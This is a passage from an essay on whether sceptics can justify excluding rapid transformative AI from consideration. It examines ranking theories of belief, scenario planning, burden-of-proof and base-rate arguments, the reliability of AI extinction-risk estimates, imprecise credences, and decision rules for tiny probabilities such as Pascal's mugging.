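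The forecaster updates on evidence by adding its rank under each hypothesis to the rank of that hypothesis, then subtracting the smallest total from all of them. Suppose they learn that AI systems planned and carried out a year's experiments at a leading laboratory. They rank this news 4 if progress is slow, 2 if it is moderate and 0 if it is rapid. The totals are 4, 2 and 7, and subtracting 2 leaves 2, 0 and 5. The table shows how the ranks change if news of the same strength keeps arriving.

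| Pieces of evidence | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

After the fourth piece of evidence, the forecaster disbelieves in slow and moderate progress, and so believes in rapid progress. Had they started with a rank of infinity for rapid progress, it would have stayed there, because subtracting a finite number from infinity leaves infinity. And if they then saw something they had also thought impossible under slow and moderate progress, they would have to subtract infinity from infinity, which is undefined. A credence of zero creates the same problem.

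Spohn also allowed for doubts about the evidence. If a person comes to believe A with firmness n, the new rank of any hypothesis B is the smaller of κ(B | A) and n + κ(B | not A). Spohn ranks his own sources, from least to most firmly believed, as reading something in a newspaper, hearing it himself, being told it by his wife, and seeing it.

Giving a hypothesis maximal surprise corresponds to excluding it, since ordinary learning can't restore it. High but finite surprise is only firm disbelief. A sceptic who gives rapid progress a rank of 70 could ignore it in nearly all their plans and still be persuaded by enough evidence. Spohn usually reserves infinite ranks for contradictions, and transformative AI is not a contradiction.

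Shackle also proved that if a hypothesis becomes less surprising to someone, they should be at least somewhat surprised by that change. In the example, the first piece of news had a rank of 2 before it arrived, so the forecaster did not expect it. Suppose a sceptic would not be at all surprised to read such news next year and to find rapid progress less surprising as a result. That sceptic should already find rapid progress less surprising. Steele and Stefánsson's principle about expected changes in credence is similar.

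### Scenario planning

Shackle also had a rule for making decisions. For each option, a person imagines the possible gains and losses and how surprising each would be. They then compare the options using only the most striking gain and the most striking loss of each, the "focus outcomes". In Derbyshire's example, an entrepreneur considers investing $5,000. The focus gain is $25,000, with a surprise of about 4 out of 10, and the focus loss is $10,000, with a surprise of about 3.

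Derbyshire thinks that potential surprise can provide a theory for scenario planning, in which organisations prepare for several different futures without predicting which will happen. The oil company Shell made the method famous in the 1970s. It had worked through an oil crisis scenario before the real crises came, and cut its production capacity when they did. Shackle later wrote to Shell's chief economist, Michael Jefferson, about the "essential unity" between his ideas and the company's methods. Jefferson recalled that the planners deliberately attached no probabilities to their scenarios, because when they did, people lost interest in unlikely futures that could do great damage.

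In the usual version of the method, planners choose two important uncertainties, set two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, and write a scenario for each of the four combinations. For AI, the uncertainties could be how fast the technology improves and how readily businesses adopt it. One of the four scenarios would combine rapid improvement with eager adoption, which is more or less rapid transformative AI. A sceptical planner would have to help write it unless they thought either outcome implausible. In practice, the method therefore tends to bring extreme possibilities into consideration.

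Shell's success is a single famous case and can't show that scenarios work better than probabilities. Derbyshire also cites a 2025 randomised trial in which people gave more extreme values when asked for surprising outcomes than when asked for extreme but still probable ones. He says the trial didn't directly test Shackle's theory. It does suggest that talking about probability narrows what people imagine, though more extreme answers aren't necessarily more accurate.

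### Objections and replies

Shackle's theory compares options only by their focus gains and focus losses, so it ranks two pension plans with the same focus outcomes equally, even if one does better in every other future. Derbyshire replies that attention to the best and worst cases is desirable when a decision can't be undone. He argues that it might have led the British government to impose a strict quarantine sooner in early 2020, when by one estimate acting a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. That is a reason to examine extremes closely, but not to ignore the outcomes between them. Earl (2024), in *G. L. S. Shackle's introspective behavioral economics*, defends the theory as a forerunner of Herbert Simon's satisficing (settling for what is good enough) and prospect theory, two influential accounts of how people actually choose. This defence supports Shackle's theory more as a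 description of how people choose than as a guide to choosing rationally.

A second difficulty is that surprise doesn't accumulate across hypotheses as probability does. In the earlier example, 100 independent routes to AGI, each with a 1% chance, gave a 63% chance that at least one would succeed. If each route has a surprise of 7, the surprise that at least one succeeds is still 7. This protects people from advocates who exploit unpacking, but it also hides a real accumulation of risk. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, one of which must win, a ticket holder following Shackle's rules must give every ticket zero surprise, so they can't believe to any degree that their own will lose. Spohn knows of no satisfactory way to connect belief with probability, and recommends developing both theories side by side. Anyone who takes this advice will still need probabilities to add up risks.

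Surprise is also hard to score. If a forecaster gives rapid progress a probability of 0.1 and it happens, the squared error is 0.81, and such errors over many forecasts measure the forecaster's accuracy. There is no comparable score for a surprise of 7, and no outcome can prove wrong a person who finds everything perfectly possible. Spohn replies that ranks are at least measurable. A researcher can work out all of a person's ranks, apart from the choice of unit, from what the person believes after successive changes of mind. But one person's 7 need not mean the same as another's, so averaging the ranks of several forecasters would make little sense.

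Early critics also doubted the theory's rigour. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen complained in 1958 that it had no clear and sound set of axioms. Shackle published seventeen propositions in 1961, nine of them as postulates, and in the 1980s Donald Katzner rebuilt the theory in the mathematical style of modern probability. Kwak credits Katzner with nearly completing the work of making it rigorous. Spohn finds that Shackle gave little argument for the smaller-of-two rule, but Spohn provides one himself. Once conditional ranks are defined, the rule amounts to requiring that a person's beliefs stay consistent whatever they suppose to be true. These replies largely answer the complaint about rigour, but not the ones about adding up risks and comparing forecasters.

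### Whether potential surprise justifies exclusion

Shackle's theory does support declining to give a probability. A forecaster can assign rapid transformative AI a surprise of 7 without specifying the alternatives. But they have still considered and judged the hypothesis, so they have not excluded it. To exclude it, they would have to assign it maximal surprise, which is hard to justify for two reasons.

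In Shackle's theory, a person who knows of nothing that would prevent an outcome assigns it zero surprise, even if they also know of nothing in its favour. Shackle objected to giving an event zero probability merely because no evidence supported it, since this treats ignorance as knowledge. So a sceptic who assigns maximal surprise to rapid transformative AI needs reasons why it couldn't happen. It isn't enough to point out, as the forum commenter's sceptics do, that the arguments for it are poorly founded. titotal does give reasons of the right kind, such as the shortage of easily collected data and diminishing returns, but they suggest that progress will be difficult, which is far from showing that it's impossible.

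The smaller-of-two rule makes the sceptic's task harder still, because rapid transformative AI can't be more surprising than the least surprising route to it. Suppose a sceptic assigns a surprise of 9 to AGI built on LLMs, 8 to every other known approach, and only 4 to some method that nobody outside a small research group has heard of. Their surprise at AGI is then 4. To reach the maximum, they would have to be just as surprised by the success of a method they know nothing about, even though they can't name any obstacle specific to it.

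## Whether weak evidence and unreliable estimates justify giving no number

A sceptic could argue that the evidence for rapid transformative AI is too weak to justify considering it, or that nobody can produce a useful estimate of its probability. Neither argument depends on a shortage of time, so even a professional forecaster could use them.

### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

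In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that people who expect self-improving machines to leave humans far behind have not justified the very fast, sustained growth they assume. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, multiplies a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares such curves with a 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population to infinity by 2026.

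He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims, which he defines as those with a low prior probability, require extraordinary evidence. He then gives four reasons to expect growth to slow. First, good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Second, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, so speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm makes it at most ten times faster. Third, chip-makers are running into physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Fourth, performance improves more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

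Bostrom's argument depends on an equation in which the rate of improvement equals the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of intelligence takes. Suppose the design effort is proportional to the machine's own intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, then dI/dt = kI, and growth is exponential. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which gives

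dI/dt = kI², so I(t) = I₀ / (1 − kI₀t),

and this becomes infinite at t = 1/(kI₀). He supports the assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as though a constant effort had produced it. Thorstad replies that between 1971 and 2014 the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to I, growth would be only linear.

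Thorstad concludes that the hypothesis deserves a low credence, but he doesn't rule it out. His computing figures stop in 2022, and newer ones could raise or lower that credence. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and adds in a footnote that weaker economic claims "merit serious consideration". Machines no smarter than people could still transform the economy if they were cheap and plentiful. His argument therefore counts against only one route to rapid transformative AI.

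### Evidence for a place on the list

Some sceptics would ask for evidence before considering a hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people warning that AI could wipe out humanity, defended such a rule in *Privileging the Hypothesis*. He imagines police investigating a murder without clues in Largeville, a town of a million people. A detective suggests considering Mortimer Snodgrass, though no evidence points to him. Yudkowsky thinks this is already a mistake, even though the detective hasn't accused Mortimer of anything. Suppose two colleagues name their own enemies, one black-haired and one blonde, and a witness then reports that the killer had brown hair. Mortimer is the only brown-haired suspect, so the police decide that he did it. But if a third of the town has brown hair, the report only raises the probability that he is the killer from 1 in a million to 3 in a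 million.

In such a case, the police need most of their evidence just to draw up the shortlist. One bit of evidence halves the number of suspects, so they need about 17 bits to get from a million suspects to ten, and only three or four more to get from ten to one. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who asks others to consider a hypothesis should already have evidence for that particular hypothesis.

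This rule counts against detailed stories about AI, such as one in which a named company automates its own research in 2029 and doubles the size of the economy by 2032. Like Mortimer, such a story is one of a great many that are at least as likely. The hypothesis that AI will somehow transform the economy within 20 years is more like the hypothesis that the killer lives in the north of the town, which the police can consider without special evidence. Even so, the police keep Mortimer on the list, with the same credence of 1 in a million as every other resident.

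The rule also applies to sceptics. "AI will remain a productivity tool" is a specific forecast too, and its familiarity isn't evidence for it. Yudkowsky's main example is an interpretation of quantum mechanics that he thinks physicists take seriously only because of a historical accident.

### The materials conference as evidence

titotal's visit to the materials conference was a spot check on a field that ought to feel the effects of AI early. Its value as evidence depends on how long before a transformation those effects would appear. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 20% that transformative AI will arrive within ten years, and thinks each of those years equally likely. Suppose too that AI would have a large, visible effect on materials science for the last three years before it arrived. If it is coming within the decade, the chance of seeing no large effect in 2025 is 0.7, because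 only an arrival in the first three years would be visible yet. If it isn't coming, the chance might be 0.95, since AI could transform materials science without transforming the economy. The forecaster's new credence is

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.14 / 0.90 ≈ 0.16.

The quiet conference has lowered it from 20% to about 16%. The table shows how the result changes with the length of the warning.

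| Years of warning | Chance of a quiet conference if transformative AI arrives within ten years | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 3% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

To reach 1%, the forecaster would have to put the chance in the middle column at about 0.04, which means 9.6 years of warning, and to reach 0.1%, at about 0.004. titotal thought that AI could not go from having little effect on research to automating it within a few years, so a long warning may fit titotal's view. But then the case for dismissal rests mostly on the belief that change is slow, which a single conference can't confirm.

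History offers some support for the view that AI will spread slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that electricity hardly affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories around it. They expect AI to take decades as well. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claims that advanced AI will be slow to spread and that strict speed limits apply to AI progress.

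Checking other fields in the same year would provide less evidence than returning to the same conference a few years later. If transformative AI is seven years away and signs of it appear only three years ahead, chemistry and biology conferences will show no signs this year either. The first visit is still strong evidence about the near future. If signs would appear three years ahead, their absence rules out transformative AI within three years.

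### Who has the burden of proof

Karnofsky notes that many people find transformative AI this century too wild an idea to accept without very good arguments. He thinks they usually have a simple comparison in mind. For example, someone who says their start-up will be the next Google has to explain how it differs from the vast number that won't be. The comparison provides a prior probability, and the burden of proof is the amount of evidence needed to overcome it.

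Different comparisons give very different priors. Karnofsky thinks there is a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If humanity lasts between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, the prior that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. He argues that this century is far from typical, since the economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all the earlier ones together, but he accepts that some burden of proof remains.

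Another comparison looks only at how long and how hard people have tried to build AGI without success. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Karnofsky then helped to run, used this method and dated the start of the effort to 1956. Thousands of years of failure would make success in the next few decades unlikely, but a few decades of failure are only weak evidence against it. Open Philanthropy's best guesses were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky's own figures in 2021 for the same years were more than 10%, about 50% and about two-thirds.

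How much evidence an advocate needs depends largely on the prior. To raise a credence from 8% to 10%, they need evidence 1.3 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. To reach 10% from 1%, they need evidence 11 times as likely, and from 1 in 100,000, about 11,000 times. A sceptic who accepts the 8% prior needs evidence 87 times as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true to lower the credence to 0.1%. Sceptics can reject that prior, and Karnofsky himself admits that two centuries of steady economic growth make him doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. But a sceptic who proposes a lower prior is still assigning the hypothesis a credence.

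The burden also depends on how much an advocate claims. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish "strong transformationalists", who think AI is bound to transform society, from "weak" ones, who think it likely. They argue that the strong position has a formidable burden because it relies on contestable beliefs about history and the long-term course of technology as well as on technical knowledge. An advocate who claims only a 10% chance has much less to prove, and doubts about whether transformation is inevitable don't rebut that claim.

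### Why estimates of extinction differ so much

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate. The first is to use records of similar cases, as insurers do, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is to use a model, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from well-understood physics and thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of AI. The third is personal judgement, but people's judgements differ enormously.

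In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert ended up at 3% and the median forecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, which is at least 100 times what the lowest quarter of the forecasters said.

Track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under the commonly used logarithmic scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell which was better. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that then happens. This gives an unsure forecaster an incentive to choose a number near the top of their range.

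titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, gives further grounds for distrust. When researchers asked members of the public for a percentage, the median answer for extinction from AI was 2%. When they asked for odds of "1 in X", after giving examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, it was 1 in 30 million. At least one of these answers must be wildly wrong.

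titotal also describes a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and says, out of modesty, that there is a 5% chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Errors in the other direction are just as easy. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump six hurdles on the way to the Republican nomination and a 50% chance of clearing each, which comes to about 2%. If clearing one hurdle made the next easier, so that each chance was really 85%, the answer would have been 38%.

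titotal concludes that estimates of extinction risk are more likely to confuse than to inform. That doesn't amount to ignoring the subject: in June 2025, titotal published a long critique of the forecasting models behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. titotal also thinks people can be sure that something is very unlikely without having a precise figure for it, such as Vladimir Putin dying next year after slipping on a banana peel. This is a good defence of declining to give an exact number, but it works because everyone knows how rarely people die in this way. For transformative AI, sceptics need some other reason to be sure.

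All these figures concern extinction, which requires more than the arrival of transformative AI. If we ignore extinction from weaker systems, the chance of extinction from AI is the chance that transformative AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. An estimate of 3% could come from a 50% chance of arrival and a 6% chance that it then kills everyone, or from the reverse. People can agree about when the technology will arrive and still differ by a factor of a hundred on the chance of extinction.

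Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to these forecasts as an academic exercise, and think such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They also think forecasters can usefully predict economic effects and other milestones, provided the questions are clear. Their argument therefore gives little support to someone who refuses to estimate when AI will transform the economy, even though that event would also be unusual, far off and hard to define.

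Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute repeats that risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". They call their own forecast of slow change the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. They come closer to exclusion when they reject scenarios in which AI takes off suddenly, though they want governments to be ready to change course in case their forecast is wrong. A sceptic can also make forecasts that others can check without giving any probabilities. For example, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), a joint statement with the AI 2027 team, predicts that AI will reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028. It also predicts that, unless strong AGI arrives first, AI will remain unfit until at least 2029 for uses that demand very high reliability.

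### In defence of numbers

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. One reader might take a "negligible" risk to mean 1 in a million, and another 1 in 100. Numbers also make changes of opinion visible. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while news reports pointed in both directions. Russia invaded on 24 February. That question was much easier than one about extinction, because forecasters could watch an army gather and knew the answer within weeks.

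Giving numbers can also expose mistakes in reasoning, even if the numbers are inaccurate. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in a million. They also think there is a 1% chance of a devastating AI-assisted cyberattack, and say that such an attack would raise their estimate to 1 in 1,000. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a 1 in 1,000 risk already implies an overall risk of at least 1 in 100,000. If they had only called the risk negligible, they might never have noticed the inconsistency.

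A more ambitious reply is that nobody can avoid having a number, because their actions reveal one. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend some policies, such as encouraging companies to release their models openly, that they expect to help if AI is a normal technology but that might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Suppose such a policy does an amount of good B in the first case and an amount of harm C in the second. If p is the probability of the second case, the policy is worthwhile on average when

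(1 − p) × B > p × C, or p < B / (B + C).

If the harm would be 99 times as great as the good, anyone who recommends the policy on these grounds is acting as if p is below 1%.

But this calculation gives only an upper limit, and it assumes that the person is trying to do the most good on average. Narayanan and Kapoor partly have a different aim, because they believe that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone might recommend the same policy without ever having heard of superintelligence, and it would be odd to say that they had a credence in it. So we can't conclude from a sceptic's actions that they have a hidden number. But a sceptic who declines to give a number still has to choose what to do, and that choice may be a bad one if the hypothesis is true.

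### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, criticises people who conclude that everything will be fine because nobody knows what will happen. He is responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, that every detailed future for AI is a distant possibility, and that society should go ahead with AI. Alexander asks readers to imagine a starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth, and argues that not knowing what to expect from it would be no reason to relax.

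Alexander considers three ways to repair the argument. The first is to say that the risk from a new invention must be tiny because inventions have never wiped out humanity. But someone could also put the risk near 100% because more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors. The second is to list 100 possible outcomes and give extinction 1% as one of them, which wrongly assumes that all 100 are equally likely. The third is to treat anything unproven as impossible. He compares this with doctors who took the lack of studies on whether the new coronavirus could spread between people as a sign that it couldn't.

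This third version is closest to exclusion, and Alexander's objection to it is sound. A lack of evidence counts against a hypothesis only if evidence would probably have turned up by now, as in the calculation about the materials conference. But he also recommends a credence of 50% in a statement about which one knows nothing, such as "bloxors are greeblic", and three or more rival statements can't all have a credence of 50%. The man who assigned 5% to the volcano made a similar mistake. Ignorance doesn't show whether a risk is small or substantial.

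Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and one of their readers asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. They can consistently hold that a policy would raise a risk of unknown size, but they need an argument about the policy's effects that doesn't depend on the estimates they reject.

### Giving a range

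A forecaster who distrusts single numbers but doesn't want to ignore the hypothesis can give a range of probabilities, called an imprecise credence. If the range for transformative AI within ten years is 1% to 30%, the quiet conference, with three years' warning, lowers it to between 0.7% and 24%. This represents weak evidence more faithfully than a single figure would. But the forecaster still has to choose the endpoints, and may have no better reason for 30% than for 20% or 40%.

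Ranges also make it harder to decide what to do. Suppose transformative AI would cost a worker $20,000, and a $1,000 course would prevent the loss. The course pays for itself on average if the probability is above 5%. With a range of 0.7% to 24%, the expected loss without the course is between $140 and $4,800, so some probabilities in the range favour taking it and others don't. A permissive rule allows either choice. Under a cautious rule, the worker chooses the option with the smaller worst-case expected loss. This is $1,000 with the course and $4,800 without it, so the worker takes the course. A sceptic who follows the cautious rule and raises the top of their range out of modesty will therefore make more of the choices a believer would make.

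Another difficulty arises when offers come one after another. A person whose range is 0.1% to 30% can refuse to buy or sell the $1,000 ticket on transformative AI at any price from $1 to $300. If someone offers them $200 for a ticket, and someone else then offers to sell them an identical one for $100, they may turn down both offers, although accepting both would have earned them $100 whatever happened. If they know that both offers are coming, they can treat them as a package and accept. Otherwise, they can miss a guaranteed profit even though their credences permit each refusal.

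Some people who hold a range of credences follow a more conservative rule and change their plans only when every credence in the range favours the change. Under this rule, the worker skips the course until the lower end of the range rises above 5%. Until then, the worker behaves like someone who has excluded transformative AI. Unlike that person, though, the worker keeps updating the range, so ordinary evidence can eventually change the decision.

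## Whether high stakes forbid exclusion

People often prepare for things they think unlikely. Someone who lives near a nuclear power station may be almost certain it will never fail and still want engineers there to keep it safe. The philosopher Richard Chappell used this example to argue that even agnostics, people with no settled view of how likely a global catastrophe is, should prepare for one. He thinks agnostics should divide their credence among several ways of estimating the risk, some of which give much higher figures than others. Suppose three methods put the risk for this century at 0.001%, 0.1% and 5%. If an agnostic trusts them equally, the average is 1.7%, and nearly all of it comes from the highest estimate. Chappell's own figure is about 1%, though he admits he more or less made it up.

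A sceptic can object to the choice of methods, since the average falls to about 0.05% without the third. Deciding whether a method deserves any weight is much the same as deciding whether a hypothesis deserves consideration, so the argument works only on people who already give the pessimistic third method some weight.

### Chappell's argument and its premises

Chappell (2026), in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, later offered a minimal argument about AI in particular, aimed at people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all:

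1. Humanity will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance that it will arrive within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long.
3. Even if progress is slower, people could gradually lose power to machines.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or loss of power. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is such a risk.
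5. AI therefore warrants urgent investigation and precautions.

He asked those who disagreed to name the premise they rejected. Most of the replies attacked the first.

An AI researcher argued that each decade in which superintelligence might arrive has a far less than 1% chance of being the one when it does. Spreading the probability evenly across decades gives that result only if there are more than 100 of them, or if superintelligence will probably never arrive. Chappell answered that some decades are more likely than others. He would expect superintelligence to arrive when AI has recently made surprising progress and a fair number of experts think superintelligence could come soon, rather than before any such signs or centuries after them.

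A 1% chance in every five-year period adds up to about 18% over a century (1 − 0.99²⁰). So a person who puts the chance for the century at 18% or more, but thinks 1% is too high for the next five years, must think the chance is lower in those years than in the average five-year period. That could be reasonable if important pieces are missing. The researcher thought they were, because the systems of January 2026 could not work out which abilities they lacked and then learn them efficiently. This judgement needs checking again as the systems change.

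The researcher added that most of the ideas behind modern AI are old, and that fast early progress is a poor guide to later progress. Ada Lovelace warned in 1843 against exaggerating what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do, and the first general-purpose electronic computer was not built for another hundred years. Chappell replied that Lovelace should still have allowed a small chance of rapid progress, even if she was 99% sure of an obstacle ahead.

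"Reasonable uncertainty" can't justify the 1% by itself, or the man who knew nothing about volcanoes would have been right to fear Yellowstone. The premise needs evidence about AI, and Chappell relied partly on what experts believe. One reader objected that far more professors believe in Hinduism than in near-term AGI, and asked whether Hinduism should therefore get a credence above 1%. Another replied that AGI, unlike the supernatural, doesn't conflict with known physics, and that large companies with real achievements are trying to build it. As a rough estimate, this second reader spread a 25% chance over 100 years evenly, which gives 2.5% per decade, then cut that to a fifth for the coming decade. The reader thought the resulting 0.5% was still worth worrying about, so Chappell's conclusion may hold even if his 1% is too high.

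The second premise drew a different objection. A reader guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was 1 in 10 million, which the reader thought too low to call for urgent action, though enough to justify some research and precautions. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving in that time, this guess implies that, if it did arrive, the chance of it killing everyone before the decade ended would be at most 1 in 100,000. The reader must therefore be extremely confident either that superintelligence won't arrive within ten years or that people would survive for at least a few years after it did.

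The third premise is vague. A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* points out that people might receive less than 1% of the world's income and still live well, which is very different from poverty and oppression under machines. Chappell needs the worse outcome to be credible.

Against the fourth premise, the AI researcher argued that plenty of people already work on AI safety and that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. Chappell said he didn't know enough about the research to comment. But the researcher's arguments are reasons for a donor to spend the next dollar elsewhere. A donor who chooses malaria nets for those reasons has compared AI with other causes, so they haven't excluded it from consideration.

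Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, had already defended the general principle behind the argument. If one credible model implies extremely high stakes, a 1% credence in it makes the expected stakes high whatever the other models imply, unless equally high opposing stakes cancel them out. The post *Epistemics (Part 10)* calls this "the nontrivial probability gambit".

Chappell also borrowed from Toby Ord and colleagues (2010) the point that when an argument yields a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is wrong may be much larger. Suppose a sceptic's reasoning puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a million, and the sceptic is 99% sure that the reasoning is sound. Suppose also that the risk would be 5% if the reasoning were unsound. The overall risk is then about 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the sceptic's figure. The sceptic can dispute the 5%, since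 a flaw in an argument against a hypothesis isn't evidence for the hypothesis, but would then have to say what the risk would be instead.

### The heater and the demon

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because they might gain an infinite reward and had little to lose. Byrnes used the name "Pascal's wager" for any case in which people prepare for a danger because there is a slight chance that it will happen. He accused titotal of the reverse, which is failing to prepare because there is a slight chance that it won't. Byrnes agreed that AI might stall again, but a heater beside the curtains might not start a fire either. If the heater has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down a $300,000 house this winter, the expected loss is $300, so moving it is worth the few seconds it takes.

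This is a good reply to anyone whose only reason for doing nothing is that the danger might not come. titotal had other reasons, such as the size of the gap between current AI and a machine that could do a materials scientist's whole job. The dispute over how much confidence those reasons justify is about probability.

The commenter who defended exclusion compared the danger instead to the heater summoning the demon Asmodeus. However terrible the demon is, the householder has no reason to act, because the heater is no more likely to summon him than the kettle is and might just as well keep him away. The commenter also changed the precaution from moving the heater, as Byrnes wanted, to doing without one.

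It is sensible to worry about a heater beside curtains because such fires have happened many times and everyone knows how heat sets cloth alight. The demon has no past cases and no known mechanism. Transformative AI has no past cases either, so whether it is more like the heater or the demon depends mostly on whether anyone can describe how it could come about. We know part of how it could, since human brains show that a physical system can do science, and people are trying to build machines that do it. The demon comparison fits only if current research makes such machines no more likely than any other activity does. That is very hard to believe about all methods over the next 30 years, but easier to believe about LLMs alone over the next few years.

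Both sides could test this by naming an ability they agree AGI needs and current systems lack, then watching whether research brings it closer. Steady improvement would favour the heater. Years of heavy spending without improvement would favour the demon, at least for the methods researchers had tried.

### Pascal's mugging

Some philosophers think that people must be free to ignore small enough probabilities, or anyone with a wild enough story could control them. The standard example is Pascal's mugging, which Bostrom published in 2009 after informal discussions among Yudkowsky and others. In the version told by Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a stranger asks you for a little money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. Suppose your credence that this is true is one in a trillion. A thousand quadrillion is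 10¹⁸, so the expected gain is

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁶ happy days.

A person who maximises expected utility and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be should pay the stranger. If they have less credence in the stranger's promise, the stranger can compensate by promising more.

Putting an upper limit on utility avoids this, but Kosonen points out that saving some very large number of lives for certain would then be better than a near-certain chance of saving any larger number, however large.

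In his collected forum comments, Chappell prefers to lower the credence in proportion as the promise grows. If your credence in a promise of N days is never above 1/(10N), the expected gain is never more than a tenth of a day. There is some sense in this, since a liar can just as easily name a bigger number. Chappell finds the stakes of human extinction much more credible than the mugger's, but accepts that others may not share that judgement. His principle about high stakes therefore can't show that a sceptic's credence is too low, because it applies only once a model warrants some credence.

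### Ignoring very small probabilities

A third response is to treat any sufficiently small probability as zero when making decisions. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in the 18th century for the St. Petersburg game, in which a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if that takes n flips. Each possible value of n adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = $1 to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. The French naturalist Buffon and the mathematician Condorcet each suggested a threshold. In 2014, Nicholas Smith argued that people may ignore such probabilities but don't have to, because any rule for a practical activity allows some margin of error. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) also defends ignoring them, on the grounds that people who always maximise expected utility will sometimes needlessly end up poor and close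 to death.

The last column of the table shows roughly what the game is worth to someone who ignores every outcome below the threshold.

| Proposer | Threshold | Basis | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day | $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's | $17 |
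| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | A personal choice, within reason | $50 |

Chappell's 1% is far above all three thresholds, and even Bouchard's ceiling of 1 in 5,000 is twice Buffon's. A threshold also doesn't prevent every absurd choice. Under Monton's, a mugger could still take money from anyone whose credence in the mugger's story was 1 in a quadrillion.

### Splitting a risk until it disappears

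The worst fault of a simple threshold is that its advice depends on how finely a person divides up the possibilities. Suppose someone ignores everything less likely than 1 in 100,000 and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade at 1 in 100. That is 1,000 times the threshold, so they take it seriously. Now they list the possible catastrophes separately, by the week in which each would begin and the company that would cause it. With about 500 weeks and 20 companies there are 10,000 variants. If these are equally likely, each has a probability of

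0.01 / 10,000 = 1 in 1,000,000,

which is a tenth of the threshold. The person ignores every variant, and with them the whole 1%, although the danger is exactly what it was before.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls the approach "inescapably partition-sensitive" for this reason. He adds that it makes people indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both fall below the threshold, and leads them to disregard how bad the ignored outcomes would be.

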